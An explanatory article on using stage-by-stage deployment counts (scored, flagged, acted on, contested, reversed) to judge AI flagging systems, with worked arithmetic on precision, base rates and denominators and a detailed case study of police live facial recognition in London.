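# Stage-by-stage deployment statistics as a way to hold AI systems to account

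## What a benchmark score leaves out

Stage-by-stage deployment statistics count what an AI system did in actual use: how many cases it processed, how many it flagged, what people or software then did about those cases, and how many of the flags later proved right or wrong. They suit systems that search many cases for the few of interest. Police forces, social media platforms, hospitals and benefit agencies all run such systems, and some of them publish these counts. The series can be called a *deployment funnel*, since each count is usually smaller than the one before it. The term is not standard, so an agency that publishes a funnel will probably call it something else.

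A member of the public who hears about one of these systems is likely to ask how many of the people it flagged were flagged wrongly, and what happened to them. (A flag is an output that marks a case for attention, such as an alert, a match or a high-risk score.) Developers more often publish a benchmark score, which measures how well the system did on a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. A correct score can still leave both questions unanswered. It doesn't show what happened to the people flagged, because nothing happens to anyone in a test set. Seeing why it can also leave the number of wrong flags unknown takes some arithmetic.

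### The two-by-two table

Every case is either truly what the system looks for or not, and the system either flags it or doesn't. That gives four possible results:

| | True case | Innocent or healthy case |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive | false positive |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (a miss) | true negative |

All the usual measures come from adding up cells of this table and dividing:

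- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system got right: true positives plus true negatives, divided by everything.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: true positives divided by all flags. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags: true positives divided by all true cases. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent or healthy cases that the system flags: false positives divided by all such cases.
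- The base rate is the share of all cases that are true. It describes the population and has nothing to do with the system.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both are calculated using the number of wrong flags, but they divide by different totals. A false positive rate of 1% means that the system flags one in every hundred innocent people. The share of flags that are wrong can be far higher than 1%.

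Accuracy is the least useful of the five. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of the email reaching an inbox is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine email. The ICO recommends precision and recall instead.

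Precision follows from the other quantities. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Out of all cases, a share $b \times r$ is both true and flagged, and a share $(1-b) \times f$ is innocent and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

A developer can measure $r$ and $f$ on a test set. The base rate $b$ belongs to wherever the system ends up running.

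### The same system in two populations

A hypothetical system processes one million cases, of which 1,000 are true. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 900 of the true cases and misses 100. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Of its 10,890 flags, 900 are right, which is a precision of 8.3%, and about eleven in every twelve are wrong.

The system's accuracy is 99%. It was right about 989,910 cases out of a million, but nearly all of those were innocent cases that it did not flag, and a system that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 99.9%.

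Now move the system, unchanged, to a population where one case in ten is true:

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases processed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True cases | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Right flags | 900 | 90,000 |
| Missed true cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| All flags | 10,890 | 99,000 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Precision rises elevenfold while accuracy falls slightly, so anyone who compared the two deployments on accuracy would prefer the one where almost every flag is wrong. The number of innocent people flagged is similar in both columns, at around 9,000 to 10,000, and precision rises because there are many more correct flags. A precision of 90.9% sounds reassuring, but 9,000 people are still wrongly flagged, which is one reason to want the counts as well as the rates.

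Another reason is that people are bad at this calculation. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a well-known problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false positive rate. The task is to find the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test never misses a true case, 1,000 people yield one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. People tend to ignore the base rate and guess far too high, but they do better when they work with whole numbers of people instead of percentages.

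Real systems have this problem too. US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same formula to those scores. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate (90 for the invented system above). For at least half of all flags to be right, this ratio must be at least the number of innocent cases per true case. In most places, arrests for a violent felony before trial happen in about 2–5% of cases. At 3%, the ratio would have to be about 32. Pollanen puts current tools between 2 and 6, which gives a precision of roughly 6% to 16% at that 3% rate.

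Precision also depends on which outcome is measured. Many published evaluations of these tools measure performance on re-arrest for any offence, which has a base rate of 20–30%. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 would have a precision of 57% at a base rate of 25%, but 11% at a base rate of 3%. So a reader who takes the figure for any re-arrest as a guide to violence will be badly misled, even if the evaluators made no mistakes.

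Direct measurements of this effect are rare, because they need one detector, several populations and an independent record of the truth. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had all three in an unglamorous setting. Their detector is a simple rule that scans stock-index futures prices for sudden jumps, which it takes as signs of a scheduled economic announcement. Official calendars show whether there really was one. They ran the rule on three sets of candidate dates:

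| Candidate dates | Base rate | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank meetings | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18% |

Someone who validated the rule on the first two sets would expect a precision of about 95% on the third. Huang and colleagues used the formula to calculate 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%. Validating on the central bank dates would have been nearly useless, because that set has no false cases and so can't be used to estimate the false positive rate. Across all three deployments, 59% of detections were false, but that pooled figure doesn't describe any one of them.

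The match is a bit less impressive than it looks, because they used the recall measured on each set in the formula. By their counts, recall was 90% on the central bank dates but about 66% on the inflation dates. Using 90% for both would have given a predicted precision of about 23% on the inflation dates, still far closer to the actual precision than 95%. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is stable enough to treat as a property of the test for most purposes, though features of the study and the population can shift it in practice. So test-set recall and false positive rates carry over to new populations much better than precision does, though not perfectly.

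### Other things missing from a test set

Along with the mix of cases, the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag, changes when a system goes into use. Developers often report AUC (area under the ROC curve), which summarises how well the scores rank true cases above innocent ones across all possible thresholds. As Pollanen points out, a judge cannot tell from a good ranking how often a high-risk flag is correct. The operator picks one threshold, and how often the system's flags are correct depends partly on that choice. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues compared two detection rules whose cut-offs both looked strict. One had a false positive rate of 36% and the other 0.27%. When 2% of cases were true, 5% of the first rule's flags were correct, compared with 88% of the second's.

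A benchmark score also leaves out how people use the output. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants had a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

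In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Part of the drop came before a relevant condition was mentioned, often because people left out symptoms. A larger part came afterwards, when people failed to include the right suggestion in their answer. Scores on exam-style questions about the same conditions were a poor guide to these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. This was a controlled experiment with made-up cases, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so the percentages may well have changed. The more lasting lesson is that Bean and colleagues could locate the failure only because they had a count at each step between the model and the final decision.

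Scoring on a test set also counts all errors of one kind equally. The ICO gives the example of software that filters job applications, where the employer wastes an interview if the software wrongly passes an unqualified candidate, but a qualified candidate who is wrongly rejected loses a chance at a job. How much a wrong flag matters depends on the action that follows, and the same score might lead to a second look in one organisation and an automatic refusal in another.

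Finally, a benchmark score measures performance at the time of the test, but populations change and people adapt their behaviour to the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that a deployed system is rarely a single model. It usually combines several models with data collection and later decisions by people or other software, and any of these can fail or change while the benchmarked model stays the same.

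### What a benchmark does better

Benchmarks are still needed because somebody knows the right answer for every case, including the ones the system missed. If the operator of the invented system investigates all 10,890 flags, it will find that 900 were right and can report a precision of 8.3%. But the 100 missed cases are among the 989,110 that nobody checked, about one in every 9,900. The operator therefore cannot report recall without further work, while a developer with a labelled test set can calculate it directly. This advantage depends on each case having a right answer. For questions such as whether a post is offensive, the ICO warns that the "right" answers may just be the average opinion of the people who labelled the data.

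The other advantage is that two developers can compare their systems by running them on the same cases with the same procedure. Deployment counts almost never allow this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with driverless cars. California has required companies to report disengagements, which are moments in a road test when the automated driving is switched off or a human takes over. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a low rate might mean a good system or an easy road. Federal crash reports don't include the miles driven, and a company that drives more will crash more. Comparisons that do include mileage are stronger, but they still have to match places and driving conditions. Similarly, two hospitals running identical software will report different precision if one of them has sicker patients.

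A developer can also run a benchmark before anyone gets hurt, which is not true of deployment counts.

Test results and deployment statistics are most useful together. Even if an operator discloses only the number of cases and the number of flags, those two counts can be used to check a test result. If the test found a false positive rate of 1% and true cases are rare, a million cases should produce about 10,000 flags. If the operator reports 30,000, either true cases are much more common than expected or the false positive rate in use is nearer 3%.

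### Audits, incident reports and monitoring

Reporting stage-by-stage statistics overlaps with established practices such as auditing, in which someone assesses a system against a set of criteria and reports the findings. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits, which look mainly at outcomes and mostly after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how an organisation built and runs the system. Both can use stage counts. The counts matter most to outsiders, who, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, can often only give a system test inputs and look at its outputs.

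Incident reports start from the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Such a collection can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to count, but it can't give a rate because it doesn't count how often AI systems are used. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases rely on the media, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds that people seldom report safeguards that work. A rise in recorded incidents might therefore reflect more harm, more use or more press coverage.

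Post-deployment monitoring is the broadest of these terms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses it for any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation, from server reliability to effects on society. A deployment funnel is one small part of that. The field is young, and workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they lacked standards to monitor against and good data on the right answers. After deployment, those answers often arrive late or never. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that regulators need into who uses a model, how they use it, and what harm results. A funnel connects the last two because it follows the same cases from the system's output to their outcomes.

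Lin and colleagues warn that information about a running system's failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover unless the operator logged it from the start. An operator who wants to publish stage-by-stage statistics therefore has to decide what to count before the system handles its first case.

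## Setting out the stages and choosing what to count

To decide what to count, the operator can follow one case from its arrival to the last point at which anyone could change the result, noting each place where it can drop out or change course. Each of those places becomes a row in a *stage table*. A system that flags cases for people to deal with usually needs these rows:

1. cases that entered the process
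2. cases that the system scored
3. cases that it flagged
4. flags that a person reviewed
5. cases that staff or software acted on
6. actions that someone contested
7. actions that the operator or an outside body reversed
8. actions that a later check confirmed as right or wrong
9. true cases missed, because the system did not flag them or because a reviewer dismissed the flag

The "entered" and "scored" rows often differ because cases drop out between them. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), gives official statistics on a disability benefit. They don't describe an AI system, but the stages are much the same. Over five years, 43% of ordinary new claims ended in an award, compared with 50% of those that reached an assessment. About one claim in six never got that far, so an agency looks more generous if its table starts at the assessment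 rather than the application.

Each row gives a count, its unit, its rate relative to the previous stage and to all cases scored, and who made the decision. The last entry can be a single word, such as "software", "reviewer" or "tribunal". Kim and colleagues' assurance framework has a fuller version, a matrix of how responsible each group of people is at each stage of a system's life. Recording who decided matters most in the review and action rows. If reviewers uphold every flag, the software is in effect making the decisions, even if reviewers are formally responsible for them.

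### Two rates for every row

A US government form comes close to this layout. American health insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Insurers in most federal programmes must now publish figures on these requests every year. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, offers them a template, *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, with a count, an "out of" total and a percentage on each line. In its sample data, an insurer receives 50,000 requests and denies 10,000, or 20%. Patients or doctors appeal 5,000 times, and the insurer approves the request in 3,000 of those cases, which the form reports as 60%.

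The form's column heading shows that the denominator has changed from requests to appeals. The same 3,000 reversals are 30% of denials and 6% of requests. All three percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't work out the others.

The template is optional, and the rule behind it requires only percentages. KFF, a health policy research organisation, examined the first published figures in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). An insurer that reported 0% of requests approved after appeal might have rejected every appeal or received none. One large insurer did not express its reversals as a share of appeals, so KFF had to leave them out of its comparison. CMS (2026) has proposed a rule that would make insurers publish the counts too, and would add a line for requests that remain denied after appeal. According to KFF,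 a bill before Congress would also make some insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

The two rates are far apart in the British benefit figures. Between 2021 and 2025, officials made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment, and claimants appealed against 7% of them. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard, but only 3% of all the decisions. The department and its critics will probably each quote the rate that supports their case.

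Even the 3% figure leaves out most reversals. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, and it changed the award in 16% of completed reconsiderations. It also conceded 19% of appeals before the hearing. In total, the department or a tribunal changed roughly 7% of decisions (a little less if some claimants won twice). The "reversed" row should therefore cover every way an action can be undone.

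### Events or people

The unit is what each row counts, such as a face, a person, a post, an account, a claim, an alert or a hospital stay. Several units may be available at the same stage. For example, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the US tipline to which online platforms report suspected child abuse material. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. According to NCMEC, the platforms' reports contained 61.8 million images, videos and other files, or about three per report. Neither figure counts children or offenders.

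Events are easy to count because the software logs each one. To count people, the operator has to work out which events belong to the same person, which takes effort, produces some false matches and means holding more personal data. But a count of events would be the same whether a hundred people were each flagged once or one person was flagged a hundred times, and those are very different harms. It is best to publish both counts where possible. In its proposed rule, CMS does this for a related set of statistics, asking insurers for both the number of patients whose data they transferred and the number of transfers.

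The worst mistake is to change the unit between two rows and then divide one by the other. Suppose a system raises 10,890 flags, and staff take action against 2,808 people. Dividing the second number by the first gives 26%. If the system flagged each person three times, though, it flagged only 3,630 people, 77% of whom faced action. The 26% is neither the share of flags that led to action nor the share of flagged people who faced it. If the unit has to change, the row where it changes should give the count in both units.

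A change in the unit being counted can also look like a trend. Reports to the US tipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. According to Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, NCMEC cautioned that the drop did not mean less harm. It was partly due to a new feature that let platforms bundle reports about the same viral content.

Defining the unit with a written rule that someone else could apply helps readers understand the counts. Measures for Justice, which publishes criminal justice figures for several US states, treats all charges filed against one defendant on the same date as one case, even if they concern different incidents. Another rule might have been just as good, but readers who know this one can tell what was counted.

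### Following a cohort or counting a period

The next choice is which cases belong in the table. A *cohort* table follows every case that entered in a given year, such as 2025, until it ends. A *period* table counts whatever happened in 2025, so it may include reversals of actions from 2023.

Period figures are quick to produce, don't require anyone to link reversals to the original cases, and give a fuller picture of how much work an organisation did in the year. But their rates can be badly wrong. For example, an agency might reverse 20% of its actions, always exactly a year later. If it acts on 1,000 cases in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 300 in its third, it records 200 reversals in the second year and 400 in the third. Its period reversal rates for those two years are 10% and 133%, even though the real rate is 20% throughout.

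The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) warns that period rates for some rarer crimes can exceed 100%. An earlier technical annex, the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales*, calls period rates "illustrative rather than 'true' rates". Home Office statisticians relied on them until they could link each crime to its outcome, and now mainly use cohorts.

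The cases in a cohort take time to finish. Of the rapes that police recorded in the year to March 2025, 2.8% had led to a charge or summons when the Home Office first published the figures, and 5.2% had a year later. For rapes recorded in the following year, the first published figure was 3.4%. The like-for-like rate therefore rose from 2.8% to 3.4%, but someone who compared 3.4% with 5.2% would conclude that charging had fallen sharply. Cohorts should be compared at the same age, so a table needs to include the date on which the operator stopped following its cases.

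Open cases need their own row so that readers can work out limits for the final rate. At the end of March 2026, 4.7% of the sexual offences recorded in the previous twelve months had led to a charge or summons, and 26.3% had no outcome yet. The final charge rate should therefore lie between 4.7% and 31%. It will probably be near the bottom of that range, since the rate for the previous year's cohort rose only from 4.2% to 7.4%.

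Appeal statistics should also show how many cases are undecided. The dataset in R Documentation's *Outcome analysis of asylum applications* has one column for UK asylum cases whose initial decision is not yet known, and others for appeals lodged, allowed, dismissed and withdrawn. Readers can subtract the last three from the appeals lodged to find how many are undecided. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions leaves out reconsiderations and appeals still in progress, and warns that its totals may not add up as a result.

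For judging harm, a cohort table is nearly always the better choice, with period counts alongside it as an early warning.

### Marking a change of model or threshold

A deployed system usually changes before a cohort is finished. NIST's *Manage*, part of the agency's guidance on AI risk, recommends a database of system changes that records the reason for each change and how the organisation tested and deployed it. The operator can use this record to start a new column in the stage table whenever the model or threshold changes. Each case belongs in the column for the version that scored it, even if the outcome arrives months later. Otherwise, when a higher threshold reduces the number of flags, appeals against the old version's flags will appear beside the new version's smaller total.

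Using more columns leaves smaller numbers in each, which makes the rates noisier. An operator who updates a model every week will have to group versions, but a change of threshold should always start a new column, because it directly alters how many people the system flags.

Publishers of the statistics should also note when the counting rules change. Police in England and Wales recorded 29,669 robberies of businesses in the year to March 2026, up from 15,546 a year earlier. Home Office statisticians think part of this increase may come from an April 2025 clarification of when violent shoplifting counts as robbery.

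### The invented system after review and appeal

The invented system from the previous section scored a million cases and raised 10,890 flags, of which 900 were right and 9,990 wrong. Suppose each case is a different person and staff review every flag. If they dismiss 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, 1,998 wrong flags and 810 right ones remain, and staff act on those 2,808 people.

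Of the 1,998 people wronged, 400 appeal and 300 win. For simplicity, nobody appeals against a correct action. The last column shows something that the operator would not know:

| Stage | People | Rate to stage before | Rate to all scored | Who decided | Truly innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | Software | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 10,890 | 1.1% | 1.1% | Software | 9,990 |
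| Reviewed | 10,890 | 100% | 1.1% | Operator's policy | 9,990 |
| Acted on | 2,808 | 25.8% | 0.28% | Reviewer | 1,998 |
| Contested | 400 | 14.2% | 0.04% | Person affected | 400 |
| Reversed | 300 | 75% | 0.03% | Appeal body | 300 |

The reviewers spared 7,992 innocent people and raised the share of true cases from 8.3% of flags to 28.8% of actions, but 71% of the people they acted against were still innocent. They also dismissed 90 true cases, and the system never flagged another 100, so 190 were missed in total.

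The operator can truthfully report that only 10.7% of its actions were reversed (300 out of 2,808). Many readers will take that as the error rate, but the actual error rate is nearly seven times higher. The report lacks a row for actions confirmed right or wrong. Publishing the number of appeals would help a little, because it would show that 2,408 people never contested the action, but readers still wouldn't know how many of those people had good reason to contest it.

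The operator could find out by checking a random sample of the uncontested actions. In a sample of 200, about 133 would be wrong. Scaling that up and adding the 300 reversals gives an estimate that 68% of actions were wrong. The estimate is slightly too low because 100 people who were wronged lost their appeals, and the operator's records show those actions as correct.

Real figures can have the same gap. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers the privately run plans within Medicare. The insurers denied 4.1 million requests, patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of denials at least in part, and about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The 80.7% can't be applied to the unchallenged denials, since people choose which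 denials to appeal, and the 9% isn't an error rate, since it leaves out any wrong denials that nobody appealed.

### A blank stage table

A reader can fill in the table below from a published disclosure, writing "not published" for any missing figure. The cohort's entry dates, the date follow-up stopped, and the model version and threshold go above the table.

| Stage | Count | Unit | Rate to stage before | Rate to all scored | Who decided |
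|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | | | – | – | |
| Scored | | | | 100% | |
| Flagged | | | | | |
| Reviewed by a person | | | | | |
| Acted on | | | | | |
| Contested | | | | | |
| Reversed, by any route | | | | | |
| Actions checked, and how chosen | | | of actions: | | |
| – confirmed right | | | of checked: | | |
| – confirmed wrong | | | of checked: | | |
| – still open | | | of checked: | | |
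| Missed true cases (counted or estimated) | | | – | | |

To draw any conclusion about harm from wrong actions, a reader needs counts for at least four of these stages, in the same unit and for the same cohort: cases scored, cases flagged, cases acted on, and actions confirmed right or wrong. The confirmed counts are of little use without the number of actions checked and how the operator chose them. Without the number of cases acted on, a reader can't separate wrong flags that a reviewer rejected from those that led to somebody losing a benefit or a job. The number flagged shows how much of the sorting the software did and how much it left to reviewers, and the number scored shows how many people the system exposed to the risk.

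When the harm comes from overlooking someone, such as a sick patient, the table also needs the row for missed cases, which the operator will usually have to estimate. The "contested" and "reversed" rows are not part of the minimum, because they measure how many people sought and obtained a remedy.

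## Choosing the denominator: police live facial recognition

Live facial recognition is a good first test of the stage table because police forces publish an unusually large share of the counts. In London, the police and their critics mostly agree on those counts but quote very different rates because they divide by different totals.

### From camera to charge

Before each deployment, officers compile a *watchlist* of facial images of people they want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a list of about 17,000 people, compiled mainly from custody photos, according to Aaj News' *Police expand live facial recognition use across London streets*. Some are wanted by the police or the courts. Others are under court-imposed conditions, as many convicted sex offenders are, and officers want to check on them.

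Cameras on a van or a lamppost then film everyone who walks past. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, the software finds each face, converts its features into a numerical template, and calculates how similar that is to the templates on the watchlist. If the similarity score reaches the threshold, usually 0.64 in London, the system alerts nearby officers. Otherwise it deletes the data. An officer compares the image with the person and decides whether to stop them. The stop may end in an arrest, a check on court conditions or nothing, and an arrest may lead to a charge.

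A correct alert means only that the person was on the watchlist. Someone listed because of court-imposed conditions may have done nothing wrong since the court set them. The police partly control the base rate, which is the share of passing faces that belong to people on the list, because they choose whom to list and where to put the cameras.

### One year in London

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met's system scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Police made 962 arrests. The force announced these results in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%. That is one of at least four rates that a reader can calculate:

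| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts ÷ faces | 0.0003% (1 in 315,000) | How likely is a passing face to trigger a false alert? |
| False alerts ÷ alerts | 0.48% (1 in 208) | When an alert arrives, how likely is it to be wrong? |
| Arrests ÷ alerts | 46% | How often does an alert end in an arrest? |
| Arrests ÷ faces | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | How many faces do police scan for each arrest? |

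The first is the false positive rate. Strictly, it should leave out the faces of people on the list, but there were too few of them to matter. The second is the share of alerts that are wrong, or 100% minus precision. It is about 1,500 times higher because only one face in 1,500 produced an alert.

The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 people who aren't on the list should trigger an alert. The figure appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test discussed below. A system exactly at that limit would have raised about 3,100 false alerts in the Met's year alongside the 2,067 correct ones, so 60% of alerts would have been wrong. The Met's system did far better than the guideline, but a force could meet the guideline and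 still stop mostly the wrong people.

Critics also divide by the number of faces scanned. According to Computer Weekly, Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, objected that the Met scanned nearly two million people in 2024 and made only 804 arrests. This is a fair measure of how many people the police scan for each arrest, but it is little help in judging whether the system works, because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist.

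The seven-digit number of faces is also only an estimate, according to the Met's deployment records. The system presumably counts someone who walks past twice as two faces, since it deletes the data of anyone it doesn't match. The number of different people scanned must be lower, perhaps much lower in places with many regular shoppers or commuters.

The same argument arose in Australia in November 2026. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, an error rate of 0.00065%, and Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, lists 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of those 278 outcomes came from a separate alert, and the only other alerts were the nine incorrect ones, about 3% of alerts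 were wrong. There were probably more alerts, because at one event in the trial 15 alerts led to only ten arrests or encounters with sex offenders, so the real figure may be nearer 2%. Either figure is thousands of times the published rate and several times the Met's 0.48%.

None of these rates measures what a false alert does to someone. In London, officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Eight of the ten were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met stresses that it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert, but a table that counts only arrests would not distinguish a short conversation from what happened to Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner. Officers stopped him after a false match in February 2024, before the period these figures cover. They held him for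 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

### Correct alerts that don't end in arrest

If 2,067 alerts were correct and police made 962 arrests, about 1,100 correct alerts led to no arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the technology, concluded that most of the people flagged "were not wanted for arrest".

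This is probably right, but the published counts don't prove it. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) breaks down the arrests: 549 of people wanted by the courts, 347 of people wanted by the Met, and 85 for breaching conditions. (These add up to 981, perhaps because some people fall into two groups.) So about 896 alerts, or 43%, led to the arrest of a wanted person. Big Brother Watch would be wrong only if the system had also flagged at least 140 or so wanted people whom officers didn't arrest. Some may have disappeared into the crowd, but that many seems unlikely. The Met could settle the question by publishing the number of alerts for each watchlist category.

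The system was wrong about ten people, though the claim is easy to misread as meaning it was wrong about most. The police had put the others on the watchlist, and many had court conditions to follow. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The alerts for the other 27 were also correct, but officers found nothing wrong. Improving the algorithm would not settle whether the police should use cameras to check on people in this way, because that is a question about the watchlist.

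The Metropolitan Police told the civil liberties group Statewatch that the force's next annual report would appear around October 2026. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment up to 16 October. The rows add up to about 2,880 alerts, 17 of them false, and 1,500 arrests from 4.6 million faces. Of the alerts, 0.6% were false, much the same as before, and 52% ended in arrest. Officers took "no action" on about 1,050 alerts, more than a third. The log has no column for stops, so a reader can't tell how often in those cases officers questioned and released the person, and how often they let the person walk past.

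The log also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, with no definition of the term. Even if all of them were wrong, the false share would be only 2.3%.

The log's "false alert rate" divides false alerts by the number of faces, which can hide poor accuracy on a given day. In Wood Green on 18 March, two of the 22 alerts were false, or 9%, but the log gives the rate as 0.006%. Recalculating the rates also helps catch errors. In Uxbridge on 1 October, one false alert among 12,308 faces appears as 0.00008%, a hundred times too low. Secondary reports can also be inaccurate. Statewatch's *England* gives 44 arrests in London for the first four months of 2026, but the log's rows for those months add up to 505.

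An arrest can lead to a further stage, a charge or caution. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force had made more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and more than 1,400 people had received a charge or caution. The remaining third were not necessarily mistakes, because some cases were probably still open and someone arrested for skipping a court hearing may already face a charge.

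### "Mostly wrong" and "one in a thousand"

The Met ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of them for an independent report in 2019. Across those six, the system raised 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people and found that the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

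News reports said that the system was wrong 81% of the time, because only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were confirmed as correct. The Met divided false alerts by the number of faces scanned and put the error rate at about one in 1,000. Both figures could be correct because so few people in the crowd were on the watchlist.

But the 81% figure is also flawed, because it counts as wrong the 20 alerts that nobody checked by speaking to the person. The share of alerts that were wrong could be anywhere from 33%, if all 20 were right, to 81%, if none were. It is probably towards the top of that range, since officers looked at 16 of the 20 and didn't believe them. The most reliable figure is that 14 of the 22 people stopped, or 64%, were the wrong person, even after an officer had reviewed the match.

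South East Londoner calculates from the Met's records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure could rest on as few as eight alerts, seven of them false, but the share clearly fell.

The 81% figure describes a system that London no longer uses. False alerts per face fell from about one in 1,000 to one in 315,000, so the system itself must have become much better at rejecting strangers, through better software, a stricter threshold or both. The false share of alerts would also fall if the police got better at putting cameras where listed people go, but that can't be the main reason here, because the number of false alerts per face hardly depends on how many listed people walk past. POST cites a 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory that found a "substantial improvement" in the technology's accuracy in the UK.

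### Two pilots with one false alert each

Two pilots that ended in 2026 show how little we can learn from the per-face rate. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture instead of using a van. In its first trial of the technology, the British Transport Police (BTP) used it at London railway stations. The Croydon figures come mainly from the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The rail figures come mainly from Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, and the Russian newspaper Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

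| | Croydon | Rail stations |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 24 | 18 |
| Faces | over 470,000 | over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| Correct alerts | about 300 (estimate) | 0 |
| Arrests | 173 | 0 directly from a match |

The Met's announcement left out the total number of alerts in Croydon. The force's log covers the second half of the pilot, from January to March. In those months, twelve deployments in Croydon scanned about 262,000 faces and produced 161 alerts, all but one of them correct, and 89 arrests. If the first half was similar, the whole pilot produced around 300 alerts.

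The false alert rates per face are almost identical, but more than 99% of alerts in Croydon were correct, while none of those at the stations were. Both comparisons are uncertain because each pilot had only one false alert. A standard 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the underlying rate in Croydon could be anywhere from one in 84,000 faces to one in 19 million. The rail range is about as wide. One system could misidentify people many times as often as the other, and the similar rates may be a coincidence.

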